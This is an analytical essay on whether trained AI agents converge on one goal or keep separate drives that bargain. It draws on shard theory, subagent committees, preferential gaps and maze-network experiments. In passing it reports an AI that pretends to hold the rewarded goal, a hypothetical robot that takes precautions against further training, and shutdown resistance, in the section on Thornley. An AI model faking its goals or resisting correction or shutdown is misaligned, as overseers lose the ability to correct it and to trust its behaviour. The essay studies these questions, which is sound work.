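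*Value Formation* acknowledges such mistakes. The planner can't check its inferences against direct knowledge of what the drives are for. It may also take shortcuts, as people do when they adopt a ready-made ideology, and the final goal may have little to do with the drives it started from. As a further reason for merging, Ruthenis suggests that training might directly instil a tendency to unify the drives, because only their combination tracks reward. This is possible, but it assumes that a unified goal would earn more reward.

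### Would training select for one goal?

Ruthenis also defends wrapper-minds with an argument about training that doesn't depend on a planner studying its own drives. Like Chan, Ruthenis expects that varied enough training will expose any drive that merely correlates with reward, and will keep correcting the agent until it aims directly at whatever the reward measures. Ruthenis adds that some environments leave the agent so few resources that pursuing any other goal hurts its performance, so training removes those goals too.

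Ruthenis expects this process to push agents toward being wrapper-minds but not to produce pure ones. The process could stop halfway, as Ruthenis thinks it has in humans.

A commenter objected that the argument conflates how an agent is built with what it aims at. A wrapper-mind with the wrong goal could earn full reward by pretending to have the right one, so the two couldn't be distinguished by reward alone. Another objection was that training also has nothing to correct in a collection of drives that handles every training situation correctly. The commenter also suspected that the argument was circular, because anyone who holds that strong enough selection produces a wrapper-mind can dismiss every counterexample as a case of selection that was too weak.

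In reply, Ruthenis shifted to a narrower claim. In a varied enough world, an agent can't store a heuristic for every situation, so it needs something that generates new ones on the spot and keeps them pointed at the same goal. Ruthenis allowed that this generator might be a fixed wrapper, a product of many drives acting together, or something more convoluted. Allowing the second option is a big concession, because that is the arrangement wrapper-minds were supposed to replace.

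Turner had made a similar point in the comments under nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had laid out what he called the standard case, that consistent decisions seem to imply a wrapper-mind and optimisation pressure tends to produce one. Turner asked why consistency would imply this. As far as he could tell, nobody had ever observed a trained network with a single goal active in every context, and he offered to bet on what researchers would find inside trained networks.

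Turner's question is a good one, because the delivery robot's standing bargain would make the robot perfectly consistent even though it has no single goal. An observer could tell the bargain from a fixed formula only by examining the robot's internals or how it behaves after one drive is damaged.

Nesov later explained that he had been reporting these arguments without necessarily accepting them. He doesn't think human values have the form of a wrapper-mind's goal, but he thinks people, or AI systems sufficiently like them, would do well to build a wrapper-mind eventually, because it would pursue their goals most efficiently. Turner doubted the claim about efficiency. If Nesov is right, competition between an agent's drives could end without the drives ever merging, because the agent would hand control to a successor with only one goal.

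### Humans as a counterexample

nostalgebraist can't imagine that wrapper-minds are inevitable, and offers two pieces of evidence. Humans are the only known beings with human-level intelligence, and they aren't wrapper-minds. Machine learning models generally don't seem to be either. AlphaGo is an exception that its designers created on purpose by running its neural network inside a search procedure, and the network plays pretty well without it.

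The essay also argues that people care about things in their world models, and that those models change. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper-mind would keep the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship as its goal forever, and would use the thirty-year-old's abilities to pursue it.

Ruthenis's account allows for much of this. If someone loses their faith, for example, the planner can break the goal of serving God down into a wish for a higher purpose and a wish to belong, then build a new goal from those. So both writers expect goals to change as an agent learns, but they disagree about whether the changes would ever stop. Nostalgebraist, who described the essay as more poetic than argumentative, gives little argument that they couldn't stop.

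Humans prove that general intelligence doesn't require a single goal. They are weaker evidence about an agent that could inspect and rewrite its own drives, since humans can barely do either.

Quintin Pope raises a more basic objection, to the idea of a planner that accepts any target. A commenter called lc had sketched a wrapper-mind as a program of a few lines that repeatedly queries an oracle for the action that will produce the most paperclips, then carries it out. Pope agreed that this would work if someone already had an oracle that could pursue any goal on request, but he doubted that goals separate so cleanly from planning. In his view, a system that has learned to pursue many different goals competently will, by default, actually have many goals, and replacing them with one wouldn't be trivial. If so, the planner may be unable to separate out the drives and merge them, because its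 skill at planning partly consists of them.

An agent without a fixed goal isn't necessarily safe or humanlike. Donald Hobson, also commenting on the essay, imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. This agent isn't a wrapper-mind, but its goals are no more appealing than an ordinary paperclip maximiser's.

### Which drives survive reflection

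Turner rejects the wrapper-mind as a picture of human values, but his best-known story about an artificial agent ends with the agent's drives merging. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he imagines training a robot to care about diamonds. The robot starts with a large pretrained model of the world and works through increasingly hard tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes. Every task ends with a diamond nearby and a reward.

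The robot also develops drives toward power, winning games, human approval and reward itself. But a diamond is present every time the robot is rewarded, so training strengthens the diamond drive most. Eventually the robot understands its training well enough to see that further updates could weaken this drive and so lead to fewer diamonds, and it takes precautions.

Turner calls the last step a "values handshake". The diamond drive has several parts, including one for acquiring diamonds and one for looking at them. The second part might make the robot stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to obtain 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterward. A more consistent policy would serve both parts better, so the robot turns its drives into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and uses it in every context. Turner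 made up the details to show the story was plausible. He was aiming for an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, not one that cares only about diamonds.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the result of such a merger is very sensitive to how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. He pointed out that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might, starting from the same drives, decide to care about people who are out of sight as much as those in front of them, or decide to care about the people in front of them as little as they care about an abstraction.

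A strong drive may not survive reflection, either. In Soares's other example, a person greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it, but may decide on reflection that the unease is right. He saw nothing in Turner's story to show that the robot would settle on diamonds in particular after reflecting, since many of its drives would concern other things, such as thinking itself.

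Turner answers that adopting a utility function is itself a plan, so the drives can bid on it. If the robot foresees that a proposed function would produce fewer diamonds, the diamond drive bids against adopting it. A diamond drive that is strong at the time of the handshake should therefore block any function that abandons diamonds.

He thinks that loudness is some evidence that a drive will survive, but he agrees that the drive must also be active while the agent reflects. In his view, the pleasure of mocking people is vulnerable because it directly opposes other powerful drives, such as kindness. By contrast, drives to make diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, which they can share. Perhaps one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for staples.

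This deals with the worry that a strong diamond drive might vanish for no reason, and it also makes the outcome depend on which drives are active during reflection. One commenter expected the merged goal to come mostly from the few drives most involved in reflecting, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power. The agent would treat its other drives as people treat a craving for ice cream, which they plan around without regarding ice cream as a fundamental good. Another commenter proposed treating reflection as one more training context and rewarding the robot when it concludes in favour of diamonds.

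Another problem is that the diamond drive can only oppose plans that clearly lead to fewer diamonds. Suppose the robot must choose between a million diamonds in a sealed vault and a thousand that it can look at every day. The part of the drive that acquires diamonds favours the vault, and the part that looks at them favours the display. Because the two parts favour different plans, the drive as a whole can't block the wrong one. Soares's point about sensitivity therefore applies within the diamond drive as well as between drives. Turner accepts that reflection is sensitive in some ways, and he has called for more serious work on the question, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

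### What "utility maximiser" leaves open

A commenter asked Turner whether an agent made of drives would eventually become an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. He thought a wide range of such agents would, but he called this a mild statement. In his view, the agent's drives choose a utility function to help them make decisions, and they will reject one whose foreseeable results conflict with them. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a formula that led it to fill half the universe with things that barely resemble dogs.

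We can infer little from the label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent's drives currently interfere with each other, and it ends up with 6 dogs and 6 diamonds. It could instead follow any of three consistent policies.

| Policy | Dogs | Diamonds | Score if dogs count for 80% | Score if both count equally | Score if dogs count for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dogs | 10 | 7 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
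| Balanced | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Mostly diamonds | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

All three policies give both drives more than they get now, so both would gain if the agent became a utility maximiser of some kind. Each policy is the best one under some weighting, but the two drives gain most from different weightings. The prediction that the agent will maximise utility is compatible with any of the three policies.

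The commenter still worried that the drives, which may not be very clever, could choose a bad function by mistake, or one that suits the AI and not the people around it. Competition with other AI systems might also push the agent into becoming a maximiser before it was ready. Turner's safeguard works only as far as the drives can foresee the results. He also expects the agent to avoid wasting computation on strange situations that it doesn't think it will meet, but unforeseen results are most likely in those situations.

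### Forecasts of mixed goals

A few forecasters have put numbers on how likely an advanced AI system's goals are to be merged or separate. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers Agent-3, a fictional system from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Agent-3 can do the work of a human research engineer, and its possible goals include following its written specification, doing what its developers intended, earning reward, and pursuing things that were merely correlated with reward in training.

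The agent might also have a mixture of these goals. In a weighted compromise, it balances two goals in every situation, like someone who gives 10% of their income to charity and spends time choosing where to give it. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and another the rest of the time. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning in a pond.

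An agent that balances two goals can be hard to tell apart, in ordinary circumstances, from one that pursues a single goal but would switch to another under certain conditions. They differ in how they prepare. Kokotajlo describes a company that pursues profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck right outside its door. The company doesn't donate to relief elsewhere or plan for a local emergency, as it would if it were balancing the two goals.

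Value compilation should produce something like a weighted compromise, while an if-else compromise resembles drives that have never merged. Three forecasters estimated the chance that each kind of compromise would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because both kinds could be present.

Kokotajlo gave 80% to if-else compromises and 40% to weighted ones. Thomas Larsen gave 90% to both, and Eli Lifland gave 80% to both. All three thought it likely that even a system capable of automating research engineering would have some goals that depended on context, though these are guesses and "feature prominently" is a loose standard. They were much less sure what the goals would be. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific outcome in the scenario, where the AI systems come to value power, knowledge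 and other broadly useful means for their own sake.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo observes that an agent with if-else goals can often gain by changing itself to pursue a weighted combination, the same incentive Turner describes in the dogs and diamonds case. But the forecast also describes a process that works against merging. An assistant may at first gather information because it reasons that doing so will help it be useful. This reasoning uses computation, so training gradually removes it, and the assistant ends up gathering information for its own sake. Training could therefore keep adding new drives while the planner was still merging the old ones.

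## The view that drives remain a bargaining coalition

An agent's drives can stay separate without constantly undermining each other. A married couple can want different things for decades without repeatedly paying to replace a sofa and then change it back. The case that drives within one agent could coexist in a similar way begins with an argument about committees that the alignment researcher John Wentworth made in 2019.

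### A committee of vetoes

Suppose a committee of two has to share a pizza. One member prefers having pepperoni to not having it, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other feels the same way about mushrooms. The committee swaps its pizza for another only if neither member objects. Starting from plain cheese, it will accept either topping. But once it has one topping, it won't swap it for the other, so the pizza it ends up with depends on which offer came first.

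The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Even so, nobody can money-pump it, because it accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off by that member's own standard. A swindler would have to return the committee to its original pizza with less money. At least one trade along the way would leave a member who cares about money worse off, and that member would veto it.

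Wentworth also argued the converse, that if an agent chooses among a finite number of options and its preferences never run in a circle, some committee of this kind would make the same choices. This doesn't show that the agent contains a committee. He also conjectured that evolution would favour real subagents, because a design built from them stays free of circular preferences however selection rearranges it, while a small change to most other designs would make them start wasting resources. He thought the real test would be to look for subagents in things like bacteria and trained networks.

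One difficulty in applying this to drives is that an inactive drive can't veto anything. In the loop where an agent kept paying to swap A for B and back, each drive was active only in its own context, so neither could block the other's trade.

A veto also needs a default outcome, which drives that share a planner usually lack. The committee can always keep the pizza it has, but a delivery robot at the depot with a parcel and 40% charge has no such option. If the delivery drive vetoes the trip to the dock and the charging drive vetoes the trip north, the robot stands still, delivering nothing while its battery slowly drains. When a commenter asked which topping the committee would choose if it had neither, Wentworth answered that the committee's preferences don't settle the choice, which depends on its internal structure.

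### Trading vetoes

Nate Soares, who had questioned Turner's diamond story, persuaded Wentworth that a veto committee does give up something of value. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells the conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the resulting argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Suppose the delivery robot's routine could change in two ways. The robot could spend its nights at the depot instead of the dock, which would let it start deliveries earlier. It could also add a long recharge at midday. The scores below are invented.

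| Change | Delivery drive | Charging drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nights at the depot | +4 | −1 |
| Midday recharge | −1 | +4 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

If each drive has a veto and considers one change at a time, both changes fail and both drives stay at 0. If the drives agree to let both changes through, each gains 3.

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, while David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But the offers arrive one at a time and at random. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it.

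John and David can do better by agreeing beforehand to accept both trades. John loses 1 point and David gains 2 when they switch from mushroom to anchovy. John then gains 2 and David loses 1 when they switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Both end up 1 point ahead, and as a pair they now rank all the toppings, as one person with settled tastes would.

The deal has to be balanced, though. Suppose the robot gets eight chances to spend a night at the depot for every chance of a midday recharge. If it took all of them, the charging drive would lose 8 and gain only 4. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by using a random draw at the time of the deal. The delivery drive always gives up its veto over the recharge, but the charging drive has only a one-in-eight chance of giving up its veto over nights at the depot. Each drive then again gains 3 on average.

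Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever a committee prefers B to A but can't rank a third option, C, against either of them, its members can make a deal that makes B more common and A less common, while C comes up as often as before. A committee with no such set of three options already chooses like a single utility maximiser. So unless bargaining breaks down, the committee should end up behaving like one. They present this as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others.

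For a trained agent, the sketch suggests that drives could produce the behaviour of a wrapper-mind without merging.

### What the deal requires

The robot's deal requires some foresight. If nights at the depot start now and the chance of a midday recharge comes later with probability $q$, the charging drive expects to gain

$$4q - 1$$

which is positive only if $q$ is more than one in four. Two drives that relied on different estimates of $q$ might not have any deal that looked good to both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem, though they suggest that members with different beliefs could also make bets with each other. They also admit that their committee is oddly inconsistent, because its members plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future whenever they trade.

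One defence of this view is that something other than the drives might set the terms of their bargain, such as a designer, evolution or the training process. This seems the most plausible way for simple drives to get one. If a robot's reward depends on both making deliveries and staying charged, reinforcement will strengthen whatever stops the two drives from blocking each other, and neither drive needs to foresee anything. The kind of drive Chan describes, which only repeats what has worked before, could take part in such a bargain but couldn't devise one. However, training can only produce bargains over conflicts that come up often enough during training.

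The planner could work out deals for new situations, but it would need information about how much each change matters to each drive. One commenter doubted that subagents could always reach a deal, partly because contracts take resources to make and partly because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem shows that a buyer and a seller with private valuations can't always complete a trade that would benefit both. A similar problem could arise even if the drives aren't devious, because in Ruthenis's account they broadcast only activation strengths, on scales that may not match.

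The deal also needs enforcement. Once the robot is spending its nights at the depot, the delivery drive has its 4 points and could save 1 point by blocking the midday recharge. A robot's drives can't go to court over a broken deal as people can. The planner might be able to alter the agent so that the veto no longer works. Otherwise, something has to make the delivery drive lose more than 1 point if it breaks the deal.

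The psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of willpower suggests how this could happen inside one mind. He describes a person's successive motives as bargaining with one another. Someone who has given up drinking may want a drink tonight and wish tomorrow that they hadn't had one. Tonight's motive can't be punished tomorrow, but the person can read a lapse tonight as a forecast of more lapses on similar nights. The drink then puts the plan of staying sober at risk, and that risk can outweigh the temptation.

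Suppose the robot faces the same pair of choices every day. If it skips the recharge today, the planner predicts that it will skip tomorrow's too, and the charging drive resumes vetoing nights at the depot. Skipping saves the delivery drive 1 point today but loses it 3 on every later day, so keeping the deal is worthwhile if it would last even one more day.

This kind of enforcement fails on the robot's last day of service, or if the planner can treat today as an exception that predicts nothing about tomorrow. The planner must also be able to predict the agent's behaviour, and the drives must respond to those predictions. The baby's juice drive, for instance, would respond to a pouch on the table but probably not to a forecast of its own future influence.

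### Whether an agent has to rank everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the idea that an agent with incomplete preferences must be losing out. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that AI safety researchers cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue plans that are worse by its own standards, and finds that none of them implies it. Under the best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. But the theorem doesn't imply that anything bad happens to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

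A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap.

An agent with such a gap might trade the egg for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines this sort of money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He shows that this policy never requires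 the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

The pizza committee has the reverse problem, because it misses a gain available through an option it can't rank. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blames this on short-sighted vetoes and proposes the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by all of the agent's measures and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. Under this rule, a committee that foresaw both trades wouldn't keep mushroom, because trading for anchovy and then for pepperoni leaves both members better off. It would make the first trade without a contract, though it might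 then stop at anchovy, which David prefers to pepperoni.

The Caprice Rule forbids the robot from refusing both changes, since accepting both is better for each drive. But it still allows the robot to accept only the depot nights, which gives the drives +4 and −1, or only the midday recharge, which gives them −1 and +4. If the robot chose at random among the three remaining options, each drive would gain 2 on average, compared with 3 from accepting both. The rule can keep an agent from wasting opportunities and still leave one of its drives worse off. This isn't an error by Thornley, who was defending the agent as a whole, but a coalition of drives would need more than this rule.

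Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain trades by having the agent estimate the probabilities and treat an uncertain future as a lottery. An agent that doesn't know a trade might come may miss out, but it has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed.

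Another commenter argued that an agent should always swap A for B if the swap has a 50% chance of leading to an offer of A+, a slightly better version of A. By keeping A, the agent would miss out on A+ half the time. The other half, it would have A instead of B, and it can't rank those two. Thornley disagreed, and compared this to choosing between a career as an accountant and a gamble that will probably make you a musician but might make you an accountant with an extra dollar. A person could reasonably have no preference between these. He also showed that the general principle behind the commenter's view leads to circular preferences.

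The journal article *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* finds a similar conflict. It considers the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. The article argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys this principle, and that violating transitivity exposes the agent to a more serious money pump than incompleteness does. Thornley's policy assumes transitivity, so if the article is right, an agent following that policy would have to give up the principle, even though it seems obvious.

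The commenter came to think that an agent following the Caprice Rule in effect picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. As far as the commenter could tell, its behaviour would then look the same as that of an agent with complete preferences.

Thornley is unsure whether preferential gaps would last. He wants AI systems to have them because he thinks they could help keep the systems from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, since losing it could lead to choices the agent now thinks worse. If it has a gap between X and Y, filling the gap leads to no such choice, so it has no reason to object. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal. But with separate drives, filling the gap also decides how much influence each drive will have, so a drive that would lose influence might still resist.

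### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo's work explains in more detail why an agent might resist having its goals merged. His *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process much like value compilation, in which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and his clearest human example is again utilitarianism.

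Pressure towards simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. People feel a strong urge to systematise their morality but rarely their taste in food. Ngo expects the first general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains are under tighter limits on size and data and so have more need to simplify. Training may also make AI systems conservative, since it usually changes a network's representations slowly.

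But drives that stay out of a merger may still be narrowed or discarded. Ngo also describes values becoming narrower. An AI system that values resources in general might end up caring only about money after further training in which money is the only resource. If an agent merges all but one of its values, the last one will take up a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, and training may discard it.

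Ngo argued that as AI systems became more intelligent, their goals would become more systematised until they converged on something absurdly simple, such as making as many copies as possible of some molecular squiggle. A later essay, *Coalitional agency*, considers two things that might prevent this, efforts by humans and efforts by the AI systems themselves. For the second, Ngo relies on Nick Bostrom's point that many agents, though their goals differ, would each have reason to preserve their own, since an agent whose goal changes will usually stop working toward the old one.

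In a coalition, this reason could apply to each member, but only if the members are goal-directed enough to act on it. Whether they are depends on how rational agents emerge from collections of drives, the question Ngo thinks shard theorists neglect. In his layered picture, the robot's routines for avoiding kerbs and following streets might form a larger part that gets it to an address, and several such parts might form the delivery drive. Only the upper layers would be able to bargain, while the kerb routine would just fire when there was a kerb.

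Ngo wants a "scale-free theory of agency" that covers all these layers. He says the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often conflict with other goals, so a goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. The mathematics for this theory doesn't exist yet. *Hierarchical Agency* also notes the lack of mathematics for agents composed of other agents, and calls for a formalism in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Wentworth and Lorell's committee arguably does, since its members maximise utility and so does the committee once it has a deal. But the model assumes rational members without explaining where they came from.

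One commenter argued that a coalition of this kind is inherently unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. A reply pointed out that this is very inefficient. In the robot's case, the delivery drive would choose only the nights at the depot if it led, and the charging drive would choose only the midday recharge. A coin toss gives each drive 1.5 on average, half of what it gets from the deal. Under a rule such as Nash bargaining, which favours plans where the product of the members' gains is large, the drives would adopt both changes.

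The reply also compared coalitions to countries. Countries often fall into dictatorship, but other countries then tend to overtake them. Competition between agents, or a training process that discards the agents that perform worse, could have a similar effect on coalitions of drives. This would help only if the agent's drives had already found an efficient deal.

It may also be hard to tell from outside whether a coalition has become a single goal. In a discussion of Ngo's ideas, one commenter said that many people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If so, their stated values are those of the verbal part and omit those of the parts it has suppressed.

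### Putting numbers on the bargaining

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to describe the interactions between drives precisely enough to test. Its example is an agent with one drive toward eating doughnuts and another toward being thin, each with an illustrative amount of bidding power in different contexts.

| Context | Doughnut drive | Thinness drive |
|---|---|---|
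| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut next door | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

It isn't clear how to combine contexts that occur together. Suppose the room has a doughnut and a mirror, and another doughnut is next door. Adding the numbers gives the doughnut drive 16 and the thinness drive 12, which is close enough that a compromise seems possible. Multiplying them gives the doughnut drive 50 and the thinness drive 10. A second doughnut should probably add less than the first, but the framework doesn't specify how much less.

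The proposed experiment would train an agent in a grid of rooms, some of which contain doughnuts or mirrors. The agent might earn 1 point for eating a doughnut but lose 10 a few steps later, and earn half a point for avoiding a room with a doughnut. It should develop both a drive to eat doughnuts and a drive to avoid them, and researchers could measure how the drives' bidding power changes. A better reward function would reliably produce a set of drives that the researchers chose in advance.

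The framework also leaves open whether drives have access to each other's plans or to commitment devices, meaning ways to bind themselves to a later action. It suggests that people have such devices but that current trained agents may be too simple for them. Without some form of commitment, the robot's delivery drive can take its 4 points and then block the recharge.

When a commenter asked whether drives were supposed to be reasonably farsighted utility maximisers, the answer was basically yes. This assumption makes game theory much easier to apply, but it contradicts Turner and Pope's view that most drives are optimisers only in the way a thermostat is. It also presupposes goal-directed agents, whereas Ngo wants an explanation of how they emerge from simple heuristics.

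## Whether trained networks contain rival drives and a shared planner

Drives can bid, merge or bargain only if an agent has at least two of them, and a trained network may have fewer. Steven Byrnes thinks that in the brain a single learned valuation scores every option, so an apparent clash of drives is one score going up and down. Other sceptics think "drive" only describes a pattern in behaviour.

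### One score for every thought

In *Valence series 1. Introduction*, Byrnes imagines someone who thinks, "I could open the window right now". Byrnes thinks that one signal in the brain, which he calls valence, determines whether the person gets up and opens it. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and picks another, partly at random.

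Byrnes explains mixed feelings about going to the gym as two thoughts with different valences. Going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution is an appealing thought, and going to a loud, cold, smelly gym is an unappealing one. The person wavers as their attention moves between the two, so they seem to have two drives pulling in opposite directions.

*Valence series 2. Valence & Normativity* proposes a simple model of where the number comes from. A thought has many pieces, and its valence is roughly a weighted average of theirs:

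$$v(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the valence that the brain has learned for piece $k$, and $w_k$ depends on how the person is thinking about it. For a teddy bear on a bed, the pieces include that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. These valences are ultimately based on innate drives, such as eating when hungry. In this model, the baby's plan of carrying the juice pouch to the adult scores well only because it contains two things the baby likes.

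One apparent counterexample is that people who dislike something usually enjoy the thought that it is about to end, even though that thought contains the thing they dislike. Byrnes stands by the model and answers that the pieces can be subtler than his examples suggest. He withholds the details because he thinks they would do much more to help people build artificial general intelligence than to help make it safe. Without those details, the model is hard to test, since a suitable piece could explain almost any preference.

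Byrnes's main argument for a single score is that a person can't sit on the couch and go to the gym at the same time, so the brain has to weigh the considerations against each other somehow. In a comment thread, he says he hasn't heard of another way to do this that makes sense to him. He speculates that even a bacterium might combine food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, and change direction when that measure gets worse.

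A single score can still produce varied behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of an agent whose reward is log(eating) + log(social status). If the agent has ten hours to divide between the two and gains one unit of either per hour, then, using natural logarithms, nine hours of eating and one of socialising score about 2.2, while five hours of each score about 3.2. An agent following this one formula would therefore do both, and an observer might wrongly conclude that two drives were taking turns.

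The argument from the couch shows that an agent has to make one choice, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a single score to make it. Wentworth's pizza committee often chooses by veto, without adding anything up. Drives that take turns need some way to compare their activation strengths when control switches between them, but they don't need a shared score for each plan.

Byrnes also says that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, and that this should feel almost tautological. If it is close to a definition, it isn't evidence against rival drives, because it would also fit an agent that added up its drives' bids and carried out only plans with a positive total. The substantive claim is that the brain contains a signal that works this way, and Byrnes accepts that people could dispute that.

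*On Valence* (2023), an article in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, gives him some support. It reports a growing view that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. But that view doesn't cover decisions that people reason through in words, and a trained network needn't work like an animal's brain.

Byrnes's single valuation also has parts. His model includes what he calls Thought Assessors, learned predictors of, for example, whether a thought will lead to food. He allows that someone could view each as an independent value system "of sorts", though he suspects this would be misleading in some ways. Another commenter, who approaches shard theory from reinforcement learning, thinks that drives are just the subcircuits of a learned value function, seen in detail. On that reading, both sides could be describing the same network, and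 it remains open whether its valuation can be divided into separate parts.

### Drives as patterns in behaviour

In another discussion of valence, a commenter accepted that the brain plausibly computes a single currency but denied that this currency is what people mean by their values. The commenter regards preferences as regular patterns that help us model decisions at a higher level of description, not as events in the brain that precede decisions and cause them.

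A river "prefers" low ground in this sense. The description is accurate and helps predict where the water will go, but the river has no part whose removal would make it flow uphill. If the delivery robot's drive to stay charged were like this, the robot would have no internal part that could compete for control of the planner.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. One reader thought the overall point of its section "Against Goal Realism" was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that most of the section's arguments were too confused to be much evidence about either.

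A milder objection is that minds contain separate parts but not separate agents. One commenter says the idea that the mind is made up of agents is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and expects the first general AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, none of them much like an agent. This would be a problem for the view that drives bargain, but Turner and Pope's version of bidding requires only tendencies.

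### How to tell two drives from one valuation

A single formula can make an agent divide its time between two activities, so researchers have to change something inside the agent to tell whether it has rival drives that share a planner. They would have good evidence that it does if they could remove either of two influences while the other kept working, and if both influences acted through the same planning circuits.

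Let robot A be the delivery robot with two drives, and robot B the wrapper-mind version, whose single valuation counts only deliveries.

| What the researcher disables | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to battery level | Delivers until its battery runs flat | Delivers until its battery runs flat |
| Interest in deliveries | Stops delivering but still charges | Stops delivering and charging |

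Disabling the response to battery level does not distinguish the two robots, because both run out of power. Researchers can discover that charging has a separate source in robot A only by making the other change, so they need to remove each influence in turn.

To check for a shared planner, the researcher could damage robot A's route-finding so that it excludes routes with more than three turns. If deliveries and trips to the dock go wrong in the same way, they probably depend on the same planner. If only deliveries go wrong, the charging drive may have its own planner, or it may be a simple rule about a red light.

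A valuation made of removable terms would also pass this test. If the robot had one term for parcels and another for charge, and each could be disabled alone, a defender of the single valuation could call their sum the valuation. The main remaining disagreement would be whether the terms only score finished plans or can also set the planner's target and block parts of its search, as Ruthenis thinks drives can.

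Training doesn't guarantee that influences will be separable. One commenter imagines an extreme case in which a network is rewarded for manipulating humans, solving maths problems and helping humans. Each layer can handle only one of these tasks, and training on a task changes only the layer responsible for it. In ordinary training, one reward usually changes many parts of the network, so several influences may depend on the same parts.

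### The cheese and the corner

The evidence Turner cites for multiple drives comes from Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to doing nothing. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes and earned 10 points each time it reached the cheese.

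During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region of the maze. Going to the cheese therefore led to much the same reward as going to the top right, and training did little to favour either. When researchers placed the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese split off from the path to the corner at a square they call the decision square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese.

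They took this as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The evidence shows that the choice isn't random, but a single score that discounted the cheese by its distance would also make the choice depend on distance.

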